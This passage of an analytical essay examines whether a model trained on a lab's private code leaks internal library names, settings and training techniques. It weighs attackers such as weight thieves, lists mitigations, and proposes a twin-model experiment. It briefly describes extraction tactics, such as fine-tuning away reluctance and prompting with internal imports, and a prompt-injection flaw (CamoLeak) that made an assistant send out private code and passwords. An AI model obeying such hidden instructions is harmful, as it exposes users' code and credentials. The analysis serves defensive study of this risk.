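A solution that imported one of Google's internal libraries would fail these tests, so internal habits could explain part of the collapse in the first attempt, but probably not most of it. Competitive programming problems rarely need non-standard libraries, yet the score on them fell by the largest proportion, which looks more like a loss of general ability. With the mixed data, the model lost only four to seven points, so internal habits can't have made it fail many problems that ordinary Gemini would have solved. The paper doesn't break down the failures by cause, and none of these problems resembles a request to launch a training job.

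Seeing a project's existing code should make the model even less likely to fall back on internal habits. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model works inside public projects, Gemini for Google scored 5% higher than ordinary Gemini. It could hardly have done that if it kept writing Google's conventions into Django. This fits Amplifying's finding that the surrounding project strongly affects which tools an agent picks. A model starting in an empty folder has no existing code to follow, but customers do much of their work in existing projects, so this objection holds for most requests.

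Another objection is that a lab's later training teaches the model to use public tools. Reinforcement learning would do this quite strongly. If the model practises in an environment without `heronio`, any program that imports it crashes and gets no reward, so training makes the import less likely. The import also fails when a customer's agent runs its own code, and the agent then replaces it with something public, so the first attempt would appear only in the session log.

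But a program still runs if it uses unusual `betas`, saves every 750 steps, or files its results by team and then by run, so tests don't penalize these habits. Later training would therefore tend to remove the conventions an outsider could most easily recognize and leave the ones that look like ordinary code. This follows from how the rewards work, but nobody has measured it.

### Recognizing a convention and putting it to use

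Internal names mean little to someone who has never seen them. Google's are an exception, because it has published papers on systems such as Borg, which manages its computing clusters, and Kini and colleagues print the format of its repository paths. An outsider who saw `google3` in a model's output would recognize the name as Google's, but would learn only that the model had picked up a name already in print.

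A name like `heronio` could come from private code, or the model could have invented it. A private origin would become plausible if the name kept appearing in answers to unrelated requests and models from other companies never used it. Confirming that origin would still require evidence from outside the model, such as a former employee's account, a job advertisement or a leaked file.

Settings are harder to attribute. Many published training recipes use `betas` of 0.9 and 0.95, so finding that pair in the script doesn't help identify its source. The numbers 1,370 and 41,200 are distinctive, but a model asked for a schedule has to write some numbers and can easily make them up. An outsider couldn't tell from a single answer whether they came from a real run, but would have reason to suspect it if the same numbers appeared in many separate answers.

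Even a genuine habit may not have originated at the lab that made the model. The Information's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* describes a memo in which some Meta teams were told to pause tasks involving Claude and Codex, because the agents' output could end up in Meta's training data. A Meta model trained on that output might show habits that came from Anthropic or OpenAI. At Google, AI now writes or drafts over 75% of the code, so some of the company's internal conventions may have started as a model's defaults.

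In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organization RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, someone who stole a technique that cut training costs by 20% would gain about two and a half months of the field's average progress. The technique would be useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

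By that standard, most of the 64-GPU script would be of little use to a competitor. Eight GPUs to a machine is a common arrangement, and knowing the name of a storage library wouldn't help anyone build a better model. Names could be more useful to an attacker, since a fake message that mentioned the `long` queue on `heron-west` would be more convincing to an employee than a generic one. The schedule might be valuable to a competitor, but it's the part least likely to appear.

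Valuable techniques can also be widely repeated in a lab's code, though. When a lab discovers a better way to train models, it usually wants every team to use it, so the method becomes a convention. A new normalization step (a calculation that keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range) might appear in every model file the lab writes from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most important insights are small enough to pass on in a casual conversation, and one could fit in a few lines of code. If the lab wraps the step in a library call, a model trained on the code would mostly learn the call's name. But if researchers write the step out each time in slightly different forms, the model could learn the logic itself, as Meeus and colleagues' results on rewritten code suggest. The most serious risk in a lab's repositories is probably a short, valuable technique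 that everyone writes out by hand.

### A thief, a customer and a reader of public code

The danger also depends on who is trying to learn the setup, and someone who has stolen the model's weights is in the best position to do so. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the lab made it, unless the lab trained the model on internal documents. In that case, a thief could get the lab's secrets by prompting the model. A commenter on the post was sceptical, pointing out that current frontier models don't reveal the insights behind their training.

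The commenter's observation is weak evidence against Banerjee's exception, because a lab may have kept its documents out of the released models' training data or trained those models not to discuss them. A thief could fine-tune away that reluctance, generate as much code as the hardware allows and read the probability of every token. Once `heronio` has appeared in one answer, the thief could also begin a prompt with `import heronio`, which is much closer to an extraction test than to an ordinary request. And the thief might take a model that the lab never meant to release, such as Gemini for Google, which would have been trained on the most internal code. Still, as Banerjee notes, anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets directly.

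A customer of a released model can also repeat requests, but normally sees only the finished text, which the lab can filter for a list of internal names. If one suitable request in 10,000 produced a recognizable name, a customer who made 1,000 such requests would have about a 10% chance of seeing one. Across millions of customers, such names would appear regularly, but most people would assume that the model had made up a library and delete the line.

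Someone who only reads code that the model contributed to public projects has much less evidence. They can't choose what the model is asked to write, and the code has usually passed tests and perhaps a human review, which would catch an import that doesn't exist. The model would also have been steered towards each project's existing conventions. Unusual settings or a characteristic way of organizing files might survive, but the reader would need many contributions to distinguish them from chance. If the lab's own engineers submitted the code, these patterns might have come from them rather than the model.

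### What a lab could change, and at what price

RAND's report recommends that labs avoid indiscriminately using sensitive insights to train models whose output outsiders can see. It advises labs to review each such use and keep the resulting models within the same security boundary as the material. The recommendation belongs to the second of five security levels, meant to stop individual professional hackers, so RAND considers it basic practice. The report also lists leaks through coding assistants among 44 routes by which insights can escape, and the possible recipients include employees who lack access to a project. Its two examples are an attack that used hidden instructions and another that planted bad training files, and neither shows a model simply remembering a lab's code.

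A lab that wants its model to know its codebase has several ways to reduce the risk:

| Choice | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out sensitive directories | Recipes and logic found only there | The model is least helpful on the lab's most important code |
| Replace internal names | Names that outsiders could recognize | A complete list of names, and a way to translate them back for employees |
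| Remove duplicates | Long copies of scripts and configurations | Some of the examples that teach a model to edit code |
| Use retrieval instead of training | Everything, as far as the weights are concerned | A search on each request, and results that depend on its quality |
| Train a separate internal model | Everything, as far as the released model is concerned | Another large training run |

Leaving a directory out of the training data is simple and probably the best protection for one-off recipes. It does little to protect conventions, because the remaining code calls the same libraries. A lab that trains on as many kinds of material as Google does would also have to search its reviews, documents and logs for discussions of the code it left out.

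Replacing names could work better than it first appears, because the lab could train on a neutral name, such as `storage_a`, and have its employees' editors change it back to `heronio`. But the lab has to replace the name everywhere, including in comments and error messages, or the model will learn both names and the link between them. The method also hides only names, so the model would still file results by team and then by run, and try each write four times.

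Removing duplicates can also remove a useful kind of training data. Kini and colleagues trained their model on reviewers' comments together with the code before and after each change. The two versions are often nearly identical, and the model is supposed to learn the small difference between them. A lab could keep these pairs and remove only repeated files, but much of the repetition would remain.

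Retrieval keeps private code out of the weights, and at Tencent it beat fine-tuning. Kini and colleagues call retrieval's results "quite mixed" in general, though they didn't compare it with their own method. Retrieval also creates a different risk, because the assistant needs permission to read the private code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat that researchers demonstrated in 2025. Through this flaw, hidden instructions could make the assistant send out source code and passwords from a victim's private repositories. An assistant's maker can usually fix a flaw like that without changing the model, while a lab that finds its conventions in a released model's weights would have to retrain or replace the model.

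Of the five options, a separate internal model, which Google reportedly chose, gives the strongest protection that still keeps the benefits of training. It is expensive because the internal model needs its own late pre-training on a trillion tokens and its own later stages. The protection also depends on keeping the two models separate. If the lab trains the public model on the internal model's code or its engineers' corrections, the public model could again learn the lab's private code and conventions.

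### An experiment with twin models

A lab or university could test the third premise directly by training two copies of the same model. One copy would train on a private repository mixed with public code. The other would train on the same public code plus an equal amount of unfamiliar code from elsewhere, so that both had the same amount of practice. Later training would be identical. Any difference between the copies would then be unlikely to come from better programming skill, which could have explained differences between the checkpoints that Meeus and colleagues compared.

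The researchers should create the repository's markers themselves. For each choice in the 64-GPU script, such as a library name, saving interval or layout, they could write down five equally plausible options and pick one at random. The random selection would let them know how often a model without access should pick each option. They would then insert the chosen options different numbers of times, from once to 10,000 times, to see how much repetition it takes before a habit starts to show.

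Next, the researchers would give both twins a few thousand ordinary requests, some for training scripts and others for web pages or data analysis, to test whether the lab's share of similar code matters. They should give each request once in an empty folder and once inside a public project. They should save the first draft as well as the final code, since an agent that runs and revises its program may remove the evidence.

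To test for names, the researchers can simply count how often the trained twin produces them, because the untrained twin should almost never do so. If the trained twin produced none in 3,000 independent answers, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. With 300 answers, they could only rule out rates above one in 100. For settings, they need to compare how often each twin chooses the same value. If one twin chose a saving interval of 750 steps in 30% of its answers and the other in 20%, about 300 answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

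In a second stage, the researchers could give outsiders a few hundred answers from one twin, without saying which, and ask them to describe the lab's setup. If people who saw the trained twin's answers described the repository no better than people who saw the other twin's, the conventions would be present but would not help a reader work out the setup. The test should include at least one valuable technique that is written out in many files, because leaking such a technique would matter most.

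Google could run a rough version of the first stage almost immediately, because it has already run both Gemini and its internal model, Gemini for Google, on public benchmarks. Searching the saved answers for `google3` and the names of internal libraries would take an afternoon. It would be the first direct measurement of how often a model trained on a company's private code uses that code's names without being shown the repository. The comparison would be inexact because the internal model branched off before ordinary Gemini finished pre-training.
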